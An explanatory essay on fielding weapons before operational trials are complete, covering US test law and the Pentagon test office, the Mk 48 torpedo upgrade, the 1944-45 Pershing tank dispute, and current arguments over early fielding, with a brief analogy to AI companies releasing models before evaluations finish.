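# Fielding New Technology Before Operational Trials Are Complete, Against the Advice of Test Boards

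## Who tests new equipment, who advises and who decides

Early fielding means putting new equipment into ordinary use before completing the trials that would show how well it works there. Armed forces have done it with tanks, rifles, torpedoes and aircraft. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine on partial evidence, and AI companies face the same choice whenever testers have not finished examining a new model. Waiting has drawbacks too, since soldiers go on fighting with the older weapon and patients go without the drug. Disputes arise when the experts appointed to do the testing advise waiting and the person in charge goes ahead.

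Testing, advising and deciding are separate jobs, and in most institutions different people do them. A test board is a group of experts who test equipment, or review tests that others have run, and advise whether it is ready for use. A recommendation to wait is overruled only if the person entitled to decide hears it and does not follow it. A general who never saw a board's advice did not overrule it. A weapon can also reach the troops half-tested without anyone having objected, and in that case no advice was overruled.

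The United States has written the division of labor for its weapons into statute, which makes the American machinery the easiest to describe exactly.

### What the tests measure

In a developmental test, engineers check whether equipment meets its technical specification, such as a missile's speed or a radar's range. In an operational test, ordinary users operate the equipment under realistic conditions. The U.S. Code, in its section on the *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users". A radio can pass every developmental test and still fail an operational one because tired soldiers cannot set it up in the rain.

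A weapon is effective if it does its job and suitable if it is reliable and maintainable enough for troops to use. It can meet either standard without meeting the other. Pentagon testers usually break suitability down into reliability, availability and maintainability. The M16 rifles that jammed in Vietnam are the best-known American case of a weapon failing on suitability. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to both kinds of trial is the pre-deployment evaluation, in which testers examine the model's abilities and behavior before its developer releases it.

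Production also has two stages. Low-rate production makes the small first batches, which give testers equipment to test and let the manufacturer learn how to build it. Full-rate production is the mass production that follows approval. Building equipment in quantity while engineers are still developing and testing it is called concurrency. If testers find a fault late, it is already in every unit delivered, and all of them must be fixed.

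### One aircraft, from prototype to mass production

The F-35 fighter went through all the steps, with years between them. In October 2001 the Pentagon's acquisition officials, who buy weapons, chose Lockheed Martin's prototype over Boeing's. The same officials decide when low-rate production may begin. They started buying F-35s in low-rate batches in 2007, within a year of the aircraft's first flight.

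Different people made the separate decision to put the aircraft into service. A senior officer of each armed service declares when its units are ready to fight with a new weapon. General Joseph Dunford, commandant of the Marine Corps, made that declaration for the Marines' version in July 2015, and Marine pilots first used it in combat in September 2018. Formal operational testing began only in December 2018.

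The armed services run operational trials through their own test organizations. The Navy's is the Operational Test and Evaluation Force in Norfolk. *Operational Test and Evaluation Force hold Change of Office Ceremony* (2026), a Navy news release on DVIDS, describes it as the service's only independent command for operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above these organizations. The director's office, also called DOT&E or the Pentagon test office, approves the plan for the trials, may send observers, and analyzes the results. The F-35's trials ended in 2023, and the director reported on them early in 2024. William LaPlante, then the under secretary in charge of acquisition, approved full-rate production that March. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered close to a thousand aircraft, all from "low-rate" batches.

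Acquisition officials decided how many of the aircraft to build, the services decided when to use them, and the test office decided how to test them and then gave an opinion.

### Advice, reports and vetoes

Reviewers differ in how much power they have when the decision-maker disagrees with them. Some can only give advice, which the decision-maker can ignore with no consequence beyond embarrassment. Others write a report that is required before anyone can make the decision. The decision-maker can still reject the report's conclusions, but others can cite it later. A reviewer with a veto can block the decision.

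The US Army's service boards of the Second World War, such as the Armored Board that tested tanks at Fort Knox, gave advice that the commands above them could reject. Advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration have the same power. Their outside specialists vote on a drug's merits, but the agency can decide otherwise. The agency itself holds a veto over the manufacturer. The Pentagon test office falls between an adviser and a body with a veto, because acquisition officials need its report before they can order mass production of a major weapon.

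That middle position is weaker than it may sound. Even if the director concludes that a weapon is neither effective nor suitable, acquisition officials may lawfully order full-rate production as soon as Congress has received the report. The office's one true veto is over the start of operational testing, which a major program cannot begin until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing.

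### Why Congress created the office

Congress established the office in a defense act of 24 September 1983, which took effect that November according to the legislative history in the U.S. Code. An Arabic-language Lebanon24 article on the office's recent troubles attributes the decision to concern that poorly performing weapons were entering service after inadequate tests. The article is a weak, second-hand source for legislative intent, but the law's terms are consistent with that motive because they separate the people who judge a weapon from the people who have a stake in it. Before 1983 the armed services tested weapons that they wanted to buy, and the Pentagon officials who oversaw those tests answered to the under secretary in charge of developing weapons. Congress put a civilian in the new post, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and "without regard to political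 affiliation". A president who removes the director must tell both houses why. Under the current U.S. Code, the director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, can take their views straight to the secretary of defense without anyone's approval, and have access to all the records they consider necessary. The director may advise on developmental tests but may not run them.

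### What section 4171 forbids and what it permits

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars the secretary of defense from letting a covered program go beyond low-rate initial production into mass production until initial operational test and evaluation, the program's first full operational test, is complete. Covered programs are major weapon systems, their major subprograms, and elements of the ballistic missile defense system. An evaluation based only on computer modeling, simulation or the study of design documents does not count as the test.

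Second, no one in the Pentagon may make the final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported to the secretary and the defense committees of Congress have received the report. The report gives the director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The committees receive the same text as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it.

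Other clauses protect the test itself. For a major program, the director, not the buyer, decides how many units the government must buy for testing. The manufacturer's employees may take part in the trial only by doing jobs, such as maintenance, that the Pentagon also plans to give them in combat.

All of these rules concern production. Nothing in the section stops the armed services from sending a weapon to war before its trials are over, provided that it comes from low-rate batches. Marines could therefore fly the F-35 in combat before its formal operational test had begun. Congress added paragraph (b)(5) in 2006 to address this gap. If someone in the department decides to proceed to operational use, or to make procurement funds available, before the full-rate decision, the director must send the secretary and the committees the report on that program "as soon as practicable" after that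 earlier decision. Pentagon testers call this an early fielding report.

The director's duty to report an early fielding to Congress arises only after the decision has been made, so the director has no means under the statute of delaying the fielding. The report may still influence later decisions, such as how many more units to buy or what crews should avoid doing with the ones they have. The office has more power over mass production, which cannot begin until it has reported.

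In 2010 the office wrote an early fielding report on the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship. The Navy had deployed the first of these ships before operational testing. A torpedo upgrade from 2019 is better documented in public sources.

### The Mk 48 torpedo, 2019

The Mk 48 was then the only weapon that American submarines carried for use against both ships and other submarines. The Navy improves it mainly through numbered software versions that it develops jointly with Australia. Version 5 (formally Advanced Processor Build 5) began operational testing against submarines in September 2018. DOT&E noted in its annual report for fiscal 2018 that the Navy had put off the operational tests against surface ships because developmental testing of that capability was unfinished.

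In its report for the following year, DOT&E listed 14 torpedoes fired in trials in September 2018 against an American nuclear submarine and an Australian diesel one, and another 38 against American nuclear submarines between November 2018 and August 2019. Crews on training exercises also fired 25 at surface ships. In May 2019, while the trials were still running, the Navy fielded the new version and began loading it into torpedoes in the wartime stock.

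The director sent a classified early fielding report on 23 September 2019, four months after the fielding, and DOT&E made the report's main points public. The office had too little data to judge whether the torpedo was effective or suitable, the two things an operational test is meant to determine. It found no apparent loss in version 5's ability to find and close on submarines and surface ships compared with version 4, and version 5 did better in some tactically relevant situations. DOT&E also said that "a primary modification" in the new version was untested, but did not publicly identify it.

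It was useful for a submarine commander to know that the new software was probably no worse than the old, was better in places, and contained at least one important untested change that nobody should rely on yet. If the alternative was to keep version 4, being no worse is a fairly good argument for the Navy's decision. The argument is weaker if the Navy upgraded to get the untested change, and the public record does not show whether it did.

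The Navy had planned to finish the remaining tests in 2020, then in early 2021 according to DOT&E's next annual report, but it finished them in September 2021. The final report reached Congress in April 2022, nearly three years after the fielding. DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* (2022) reports that the torpedo was effective and suitable, though the Navy had deferred some test scenarios, partly because it lacked realistic stand-ins for the threat. But shortly before this verdict, DOT&E had called the torpedo vulnerable in a "cyber-contested environment", meaning against an enemy who attacks its electronics and software, and had told the Navy to act on the recommendations of the 2019 early fielding report, some of which were apparently still outstanding after two years.

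Nothing in the public record shows that the test office advised the Navy to wait, so the case is evidence of early fielding but not of overruled advice. Section 4171 also fits the torpedo upgrade poorly. DOT&E lists the upgrade as an Acquisition Category III program, which is much smaller than a major program. The director can designate a smaller program as major for oversight, and presumably did so here. Even then, a limit on mass production does little to restrict software that the Navy loads into torpedoes it already owns.

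The Navy had fielded an earlier model of the Mk 48 torpedo before completing its tests, which led to a DOT&E report in June 2007. In March 2011 it put version 4 into what DOT&E's *Mk 48 Advanced Capability (ADCAP) Torpedo Modifications* describes as limited operational use. This was a limited release, in which a small number of units, or a restricted version, goes into use while testing continues. In 2024 the Navy wanted an urgent software change for shallow water. DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications* for that fiscal year says the director's early fielding report came out in February, a month before the Navy decided. The law did not require the report to come first, but the people involved arranged it that way so that the Navy had the testers' assessment when it decided.

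Readers could follow this history because the test office published its annual reports. On 30 July 2026 the director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of them, saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble the details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has posted copies.

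### Ways around the rule

Section 4171 has not been amended since 2021, according to a copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* checked in November 2026, but its reach has changed a good deal. One way around it is the middle tier of acquisition, a faster procurement route that skips many steps required of major programs. In February 2026 the test office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Test office staff told the auditors that the services could use the route to sidestep testing that the law requires.

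Congress also ordered the secretary of defense to set up an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" that exempts programs from the initial operational test. The requirement is in section 218 of the defense act of 18 December 2025, which appears as a note beneath section 4171 in the U.S. Code. Instead of holding one large trial near the end, the services' test organizations are to combine developmental and operational testing under a single strategy and collect data continuously, some of it from the manufacturers. The pathway covers new programs for software and certain related hardware, as well as any program the secretary designates once the department has issued guidance.

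The director still has unrestricted access to the raw test data on this pathway and must evaluate it independently, but may not require a particular test plan or the right to approve one beforehand. The office therefore loses its one real veto over these programs. It is less clear what happens to the report before mass production, because section 4171 calls for it at the end of operational testing and section 218 does not explain what should replace it when a program never holds such a test. The director must cover the pathway's risks in the annual report, which is a form of advice.

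The same act also strengthened the office, seven months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The secretary must now request enough money for the director to do the job, and may not shrink seven named testing programs before the end of September 2027 without a waiver. But Congress also gave the director a new duty, now first in the statutory list, to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The founders of the office had wanted testers to be independent of that system. The pathway itself may change, since a 2026 Senate defense bill includes a section to revise it, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation.

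## The Pershing tank dispute, 1944–1945

No law like section 4171 protected American testers in the Second World War. In 1944 the Army's weapon designers wanted to send a new heavy tank to the front before the responsible test board had approved it. The command that represented the combat troops refused. The two sides argued by memorandum and telephone from March to December, when a general on the War Department staff ruled for the designers.

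The tank was the T26, later renamed the M26 Pershing. Each side had a historian write an account of the dispute, and both historians defend their own service. Nicholas Moran transcribed long passages from both accounts in *The Chieftain's Hatch*, a series of articles on the website of the game World of Tanks. In notes from 1951, which World of Tanks also reproduces, General Gladeon Barnes, who ran research and development for the designers, remarked on how hard it was to get "any true picture" of the period from official records. The two accounts agree on the refusals and on most of the dates. They differ mainly over motives and over who gave way when.

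### The two commands

The Ordnance Department designed and bought the Army's weapons. Army Ground Forces trained and equipped the soldiers who would use them and controlled the service boards, including the Armored Board at Fort Knox. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair commanded Army Ground Forces until his death in July 1944. Barnes thought Ordnance had to "take a strong lead over the using services" in developing weapons. World of Tanks sets his view beside that of the ground forces' historian, who concluded that the users should control development themselves.

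The T26 weighed about 43 tons and carried a 90 mm gun. Its designers intended its armor to match that of the heaviest German tanks. The Army's standard tank, the M4 Sherman, was about eight tons lighter and usually had a 75 mm gun.

Army Ground Forces had already seen several promising tanks fail. Testers found the 60-ton M6 mechanically unreliable in 1942. A year later they failed the M7, which the Armored Force, the command responsible for tank units, had been eager to have. In April 1943 McNair, Army chief of staff George Marshall and other generals watched a demonstration of a hand-built T23, a tank with an electric drive. The Army informally agreed to buy 250 without testing it, according to the ground forces' historian in World of Tanks. The Armored Board then found that the tank overheated and that its drive needed too much maintenance. Production models still needed 300 man-hours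 of maintenance for every 100 hours of running, according to a later part of the same history in World of Tanks. The Army built all 250 but sent none to a war theater.

### The argument against testing in combat

Army Ground Forces held throughout the war that no new equipment should go to a theater "for combat use or test" until testers in the United States had found it battleworthy. "Battleworthy" meant roughly what Pentagon testers now call "effective and suitable". The main reason, according to the policy statement transcribed by World of Tanks, was that soldiers should not face "the unnecessary hazard of using unproved equipment, however promising it might look".

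Some officers in the division also doubted that commanders overseas were good judges of equipment. They thought local conditions might sway commanders too much and that troops tend to prefer what they already know. Other officers would have left the decision to those commanders. Moran adds that a test in combat ends if the enemy knocks out the tank, and that if the tank breaks down, mechanics at the front have to deal with it while fighting a war.

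The policy allowed mass production to begin before service tests. In 1942 and 1943 Army Ground Forces often approved this, and even urged it, because the need was great and factories took so long to start up. The M10 and M18 tank destroyers, lightly armored vehicles with powerful anti-tank guns, went into production while the boards were still testing them. Army Ground Forces thus accepted concurrency but not early use in battle, which is nearly the reverse of section 4171.

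### The refusals of March and August 1944

In March 1944 Ordnance proposed sending eleven experimental tanks to the North African theater for "a battle evaluation". Five were T23s, five were T25s, and only one was a T26. The T25 was lighter than the T26 but had the same 90 mm gun. Army Ground Forces replied that no service board had tested the tanks and that nobody knew whether they were "fightable". It added that its headquarters "does not view with favor the idea of making any combat zone a testing ...".

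Ordnance proposed as a compromise that the Armored Board watch the tests at Ordnance's proving ground in Aberdeen, Maryland, so that the tanks could still sail by 1 April. Army Service Forces, the supply command over Ordnance, instead told it to send T26s to Fort Knox and to ship none overseas until Army Ground Forces had cleared them. Ordnance obeyed but put its disagreement on record, arguing that shipping the tanks would take a long time anyway and that what the Army learned from them would be of great value to both users and designers.

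In August Ordnance tried again, and the War Department ordered a platoon of the new tanks for battle testing in the North African theater. The department cancelled the order after the Armored Board and Army Ground Forces objected strenuously, according to the ground forces' history in World of Tanks. Ordnance also asked the Army to standardize the tank (formally adopt it as a regular model). Army Ground Forces refused because the service tests were unfinished and the manufacturer had not yet made the changes the Armored Board wanted.

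McNair also objected to the T26 for reasons unrelated to testing, so it is reasonable to suspect that he wanted tests because he did not want the tank. He believed that anti-tank guns and tank destroyers should deal with enemy tanks, and in late 1943 he argued that the Sherman was good enough to defeat Germany. As late as July 1944, his command was asking for smaller guns on the T26.

The command's conduct suggests that its concern about testing was sincere. McNair lost the argument over production in December 1943, when the War Department decided to build 250 T26s, and he did not contest the decision further. By the spring of 1944 he had accepted that tanks would have to fight other tanks and had agreed to much larger orders, but his staff still refused to send the T26 into battle untested, even after his death. They did not oppose heavy armor itself. In 1944 they pushed through a rush order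 for 250 Shermans with extra armor, a modification of a tank whose faults the Army already knew. These reached France in time for the autumn fighting and did well.

### Barnes, Maxwell and the ruling of 19 December

On 31 October 1944 Barnes told a colleague in Detroit that he expected twenty heavy tanks to go overseas in the first week of January. A letter of 24 November confirmed that the War Department was arranging the shipment. Ordnance's historian could not tell whether Army Ground Forces had changed its mind or a higher authority had overruled it. Apparently neither had happened, because about two weeks later Barnes learned that Army Ground Forces still expected Fort Knox to declare the tank battleworthy before any left the country.

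The next day he called in the officer handling the shipment and told him that before letting anyone "gum up" the works he would take the matter to General Maxwell, who headed supply on the War Department staff, and would "go to General Marshall direct if necessary". He offered Army Ground Forces twenty tanks to test at the same time as twenty went to Europe, but said that if it took the first twenty off the line, the overseas shipment could not be complete by 15 January.

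Maxwell heard both sides on 19 December, with Barnes speaking for Ordnance and General Waldron for Army Ground Forces. The Germans had attacked in the Ardennes three days earlier, but the plan to ship the tanks was older than that, so the offensive cannot have been its origin. Maxwell ruled for Barnes on these terms:

- Twenty of the first forty tanks would go to the European theater.
- They would go "with the understanding that these tanks have not yet been cleared" by Army Ground Forces for combat.
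- An officer from Army Ground Forces would accompany Barnes's mission to Europe as an observer.

This was an overruled recommendation in the strict sense, and Maxwell recorded that the reviewers had not cleared the tanks. The Ordnance history presents that caveat as part of Maxwell's direction and mentions no separate warning to the crews or the divisions receiving the tanks.

### The tests at Fort Knox

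The tanks that Maxwell released were a later model than the T26E1, which Ordnance had wanted to send in August. Trials at Fort Knox and at Ordnance's proving grounds had exposed many faults in the T26E1. The Armored Board declared it not battleworthy because the engine cooling was inadequate, the machinery was unreliable, the tracks wore out too soon, the armor around the gun was too thin and the crew could not store things where they needed them.

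Ordnance redesigned the cooling system, the tracks and the storage, and strengthened the suspension. The new version held 70 rounds for the main gun instead of 48, and its fans moved 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute instead of 400. The changes were so extensive that the tank got a new designation, T26E3, according to World of Tanks.

The board tested the new model, the T26E3, while the twenty tanks were on their way. The early results were good enough for the Army to order 2,500 more at the start of January 1945, before the board had finished. On 20 January, before the twenty tanks arrived, the board judged the T26E3 battleworthy. It still complained of poor traction, a weak suspension, vulnerable grilles over the engine and a short range, but thought the factories could correct these faults during production.

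Army Ground Forces' *The Armored Force Command and Center* (1946) describes an endurance trial in which the board ran three M26 engines to their limits. One was still working excellently when the testers stopped at 700 hours. Its tank had covered 4,056 miles and needed 82.5 man-hours of maintenance, or about 12 per 100 hours of operation. The two tanks that had started the trial broke down after 3,635 and 3,052 miles. The trials may have counted maintenance differently, but the gap between 12 man-hours and the T23's 300 is too large for that to explain.

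The reviewers' objection therefore lasted only 32 days after Maxwell's ruling. The board had passed the Pershing by the time American crews took it into battle. If Barnes's tanks left on schedule in mid-January, waiting for the verdict would have delayed them by about a week, or perhaps a few weeks if the testers had taken the first tanks off the line. Maxwell could not have known that the board would approve the tank, but by then neither side stood to lose much.

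### Twenty tanks in combat

The tanks reached the European theater in the middle of February, and the 3rd and 9th Armored Divisions took them into action before the end of the month. Barnes led the party that came with them, which the Army called the Zebra Mission. Fireball was the first of the twenty tanks to fight. A German Tiger knocked it out on its first day in action with a shell that went in through the opening for the gun sight.

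Ordnance's historian reported that commanders were pleased with the Pershings and asked for more. The ground forces' historian agreed that the first reports were exceptionally favorable, but also recorded complaints from the spring. Crews liked the 90 mm gun much better than the Sherman's 76 mm. They found the tank fairly reliable but less mobile than they wanted, and thought its armor still too thin. The war ended before anyone could evaluate it fully.

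Twenty tanks were too few to settle much. The reviewers had worried mostly about reliability, and Fireball's loss has no bearing on that. It is also weak evidence about the armor, since thicker plate would not have closed the sight opening. Even if none of the twenty had developed a particular fault, its true rate could still have been as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, assuming each tank had the same independent chance of developing it. Combat could show that the gun worked and what crews thought of the tank, but it was a poor way to measure how often the transmission would fail.

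Barnes, who led the mission that reported the results, also had a stake in them, having campaigned for the Pershing for more than a year. He used the same trip to promote the T23 and reported afterward that all the commanders he had met would be happy to have it. Colonel Dean of Army Ground Forces, who went with him and was presumably the observer Maxwell had required, reported that nobody who understood the T23's problems wanted it. Comments from the European theater later supported Dean, at least according to the ground forces. Requiring one observer from the other side of the dispute took little effort, and it seems to have prevented a bad decision on the T23.

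### Whether the reviewers cost lives

Many writers have blamed the Pershing's late arrival for the deaths of American tank crews. Fox (2013) makes the charge most strongly in *The Wrong track*, a master's thesis based on Ordnance records. He argues that the Army had the Pershing available by the fall of 1944, that senior officers actively kept it from the battlefield, and that the tank could have saved many lives and might have shortened the war.

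That is hard to reconcile with the production dates. Tank Archives (2021) also notes that mass production began only in November 1944. The factories completed 10 tanks that month, 30 in December, 70 in January and 132 in February, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. Maxwell's "first forty" were therefore all the production tanks that existed at the end of the year. In the early fall the Army had only prototypes and a few evaluation tanks, of the model that the Armored Board found unfit for battle.

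The refusals of March and August 1944 cannot have kept many Pershings from the front. In March the Army would have sent one tank, and in August at most a platoon of tanks with known faults. Moran thinks such tanks might have failed badly enough to end the program. He is less convincing when he adds that the desert would have been hard on them, because by 1944 the North African theater's troops were fighting in Italy.

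A better case against Army Ground Forces starts with the earlier decision to manufacture the tank. In the autumn of 1943, Ordnance asked to build 500 T26s. The Army refused, then approved 250 about two months later, after General Jacob Devers, then the American commander in Britain, had twice asked for the tanks and Marshall had overruled McNair. Moran estimates that with earlier approval the first twenty might have reached combat in late December 1944, and he doubts that later deliveries would have mattered much. He may be underrating them. If production had climbed at the same pace two months sooner, the factories would have finished about 240 tanks by the end of December instead of 40, and many of those could have been in action by late February. But the factories would have built them before the Armored Board's tests had led to the redesign, and they would have been few compared with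 the army's thousands of Shermans.

Weapons and Warfare reports that the historians Steven Zaloga, Richard Hunnicutt and George Forty generally agree that Army Ground Forces was mainly responsible for the tank's late production, although Hunnicutt worked from Ordnance documents and Forty mostly from a postwar Ordnance report. Zaloga also used the ground forces' papers and McNair's letters. He blames McNair's faith in tank destroyers, his wish to keep the supply line to Europe simple, and complacency about the Sherman. According to the website, the tank could still have been ready for Normandy if the Army had reached a decision between mid-1943 and mid-1944. That seems optimistic, because the first prototypes arrived in February 1944, four months before the landings.

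None of those causes was a test. Nobody could have tested a T26 when McNair opposed building it, because none existed. Dwight Eisenhower, then commanding in the Mediterranean, also had doubts, because he thought the tank was too heavy. The Armored Force had wanted a quicker remedy, a Sherman with a 90 mm gun, in time for the battles of 1944. According to an Ordnance officer whose secondhand account appears in World of Tanks, McNair ruled that out. If the Army missed a chance to save lives, the upgraded Sherman seems a likelier one than a platoon of half-finished T26s. The obstacle was again a commander's view of how tanks should fight, and no test board was involved.

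It is also hard to say how many lives a better tank would have saved. General Charles Scott, who commanded the Armored Center at Fort Knox, pointed out that the Third Army had lost 1,136 tanks since August 1944 while the Germans facing it had lost 2,287. Other commanders quoted in the same 1946 Army Ground Forces study said flatly that German tanks were superior. Scott and these commanders could both be right, because mines, aircraft and anti-tank guns also destroy tanks, and a retreating army abandons those it cannot tow.

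By contrast, a user test did keep an early version of the Sherman's 76 mm gun from the troops. Ordnance and Army Ground Forces had both approved it and hoped to have it ready for the North African landings of November 1942. The Armored Force tested it, found the gun too big for the original turret, and stopped it. Engineers solved the problem by using the larger turret designed for the T23 tank. After more tests in 1943, the Army approved full production in early September, but few of these Shermans reached Europe before D-Day.

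The rejection delayed the 76 mm gun by about ten months, and crews fought in Tunisia and Sicily with the 75 mm. The delay probably did them little harm, since the 75 mm was adequate against most German armor through most of 1943, and it spared them a turret in which they could not work the new gun properly. The 76 mm later proved too weak to pierce the front of a Panther, the German tank that troubled American crews most in 1944. No one in the Army's debates of late 1943 knew this, because no one had tested the gun against a Panther's armor.

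## Three views on when to field

Army Ground Forces and the Ordnance Department argued over when to field one tank, and officials still face the same choice. Some want operational trials finished before any unit takes new equipment into battle. Others want to field it sooner, because troops also die for lack of it. People from both camps have sometimes taken a middle course, fielding a few items and watching them closely while testing continues.

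### Finishing the trials first

Michael Gilmore, who became director of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) in 2009, argued for waiting. In the office's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016), he wrote that operational trials had again revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. He thought it critical to find such problems before production and deployment, "as the only other option is to discover them in combat". He added that refitting delivered units was rarely, if ever, cheaper than correcting the design before full-rate production.

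His case depends on ordinary users finding problems in realistic trials that engineers miss in theirs. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016), his last, has good examples. The Army planned to give infantry brigades sensors that would send back pictures of enemy activity. For some of these, the key requirements specified only that a human face be recognizable at a set distance. When the Army tried them against a capable opponent, the opposing soldiers easily spotted the large antennas that transmitted the pictures, and the Army cancelled the parts of the program it did not need. The key requirements for the P-8A, a Navy aircraft that hunts submarines, covered its reliability, its radios and the number of torpedoes it carried, but not its ability to find a submarine.

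Gilmore opposed some tests. In 2014 he advised against a trial of an interim version of the F-35, planned for the following year. He expected it to delay work on the full version and confirm what everyone already knew, that the interim version had limited military use. Acquisition officials agreed with him. He also advised the Army to call off a user trial of a new air and missile defense system that was clearly not ready. The Army held the trial anyway, evaluated fewer than a third of the measures of effectiveness, and got the poor results he had predicted.

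The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has applied the same reasoning to the recent cuts at the test office. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the test office's own staff warned that losing colleagues and expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Soldiers who know that a radio overheats can carry a spare, but they cannot prepare for a fault that nobody has recorded. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross took up the warning in an August 2026 letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), which said the cuts had created "significant and unnecessary risk" to service members' safety, among other things.

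The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argues mainly from history. Its *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* cites the M16 and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun whose failures helped persuade Congress to create the test office. POGO objects that the office no longer oversees operational testing of the Army's new rifle. The office's list of programs shrank from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times (2026), although some programs left it for ordinary reasons such as cancellation or the end of testing. Military Times also notes that GAO identified a risk but did not confirm any case of a fielded system with an undetected problem.

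If trials must finish before fielding, weapons that work have to wait for the results along with those that don't. Supporters of independent testing have sometimes claimed otherwise. In *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper written while Congress was considering the new testing office, Asman (1983) promised that the office would delay production only of weapons that do not work.

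### Fielding early

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth based his case on the harm done by that wait. On 7 November 2025 he told military leaders and defense contractors in Washington that he wanted "to operate on a wartime footing", according to PBS News' *Hegseth outlines new weapons buying priorities in remarks at National War College* (2025). Rev's transcript of the speech, *Hegseth at National War College*, includes a sentence he repeated for emphasis: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

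Hegseth did not define either term exactly. He seems to have used acquisition risk to mean the chance that a program goes wrong in how the Pentagon "build[s], buy[s], and maintain[s]" equipment, and operational risk to mean the danger to forces that have to fight without what they need. He said that if troops die or the country loses a war because the Pentagon took too long, "we have failed", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Overhaul of DOD Acquisition Systems*. Delay can kill, as a bad weapon can, but the deaths it causes are harder to see because no one holds an inquiry into what a missing weapon might have prevented.

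Hegseth also offered a rule of thumb in the speech: an "85% solution" in the hands of troops today is "infinitely better than an unachievable 100% solution" that is still undergoing tests. This is persuasive if everyone knows which 15 percent is missing, since a truck that carries less than the Army asked for is still useful. It is less persuasive if the missing part is an unknown fault. A trial is the usual way to find out which kind of shortfall a weapon has.

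The test office had long accepted weapons that fell short of their requirements. The Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key requirements in its operational test, but DOT&E judged it effective and suitable because it performed as well as the older Los Angeles class or better in every kind of mission. The Army and Marines' new light truck, which was to replace part of the Humvee fleet, was originally required to travel 4,500 miles between serious breakdowns. Gilmore's office and others advised that this was hardly achievable, and the users' representatives cut it to 2,400. Everyone in this dispute accepts imperfect equipment, but they disagree about whether to field it before anyone has measured its shortcomings.

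Hegseth did not propose to abolish trials either. He called testing "early and often" essential at certain stages of development but objected to "testing for the sake of testing". He also announced a plan to streamline test requirements and listed "excessive testing oversight" among the burdens he would remove. Six months earlier, he had ordered the staff cuts that GAO later examined.

Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn, writing from outside the Pentagon, make a more cautious argument for speed in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. When the United States had an uncontested lead in technology, they write, the greatest risks in buying weapons were spending too much and moving faster than the services could absorb. They think falling behind is now a far greater risk, because China is rapidly producing missiles, ships, aircraft and drones, some of them apparently as good as American ones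 or better. They add that equipment bought through the slow process often arrives full of errors anyway. But they warn that the reforms could go too far, and would fail if they undermined the tests of whether new equipment works.

The Pentagon already makes exceptions for urgent wartime needs. Forces in the field can submit an urgent operational need statement, a formal request for something they cannot wait for. One such request led to Harvest HAWK, a kit that lets the KC-130J tanker and transport aircraft fire guided missiles in support of ground troops. The Marines have used it in combat since 2010 without a formal operational test. An urgent need also justified the limited fielding of a large computer system in 2006 and 2007, years before its last operational test.

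Hegseth wants the exception to become normal practice. He recalled that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had to go around the Pentagon's procedures to get the MRAP, a heavy vehicle built to protect its crew from mines and roadside bombs, to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly. "We can't rely on that," he said, and the whole process should move at that speed. But when Gates acted, bombs were killing soldiers every week, so the benefit of each month saved was obvious. In peacetime, a new missile may provide little besides deterrence for years. Hegseth answered that this is "a 1939 moment", and that the country should prepare now to prevent a war. The value of fielding a weapon a month sooner depends heavily on whether he is right.

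Supporters of early fielding can also argue that no trial reproduces war, and they can cite the testers themselves. Carroll Quade, then performing the duties of director, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing in every combat scenario "is simply not feasible". Gilmore had explained that this is especially true of ships, because tests can endanger the crew. A sailor died aboard the frigate Antrim in a test in 1983, and a target drone hit the cruiser Chancellorsville in 2013. When a ship has people aboard, the Navy therefore has to fire its targets at wide angles and turn them away while they are still far off, which an enemy would not do.

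Gilmore concluded from this that the Navy should pay for a better remote-controlled test ship, not that crews should find out in battle. Still, the limits of trials are a reason to expect less from waiting, since a trial that cannot imitate the enemy will miss some of the most important faults.

### Fielding a few and continuing the tests

A limited release is supposed to get some of the benefit of early use while exposing fewer people to an undiscovered fault. Maxwell's decision to send twenty Pershings to Europe while Fort Knox tested others was one example. The test office has often accommodated such decisions. One of Gilmore's first priorities was to support rapid fielding for Iraq and Afghanistan, and his office sent Congress more than 20 early fielding reports between 2009 and 2016. He wrote that the problems described in those reports were either fixed before deployment or made known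 to the commanders who depended on the equipment.

Hegseth cited the MRAP as a triumph over procedure, but Gilmore saw it as an example of why testing should continue during a rapid fielding. The program office had planned to test the vehicles only against explosive charges of the size in the formal requirement, which were smaller than bombs already known to be in the war zones. DOT&E insisted on larger charges, and the tests exposed serious weaknesses and stark differences between models. DOT&E reported the results at once to Pentagon leaders and commanders in the field, despite resistance from the Army. The program office then designed modifications that mechanics could add to vehicles already in use. Gilmore thought the reports had probably saved lives.

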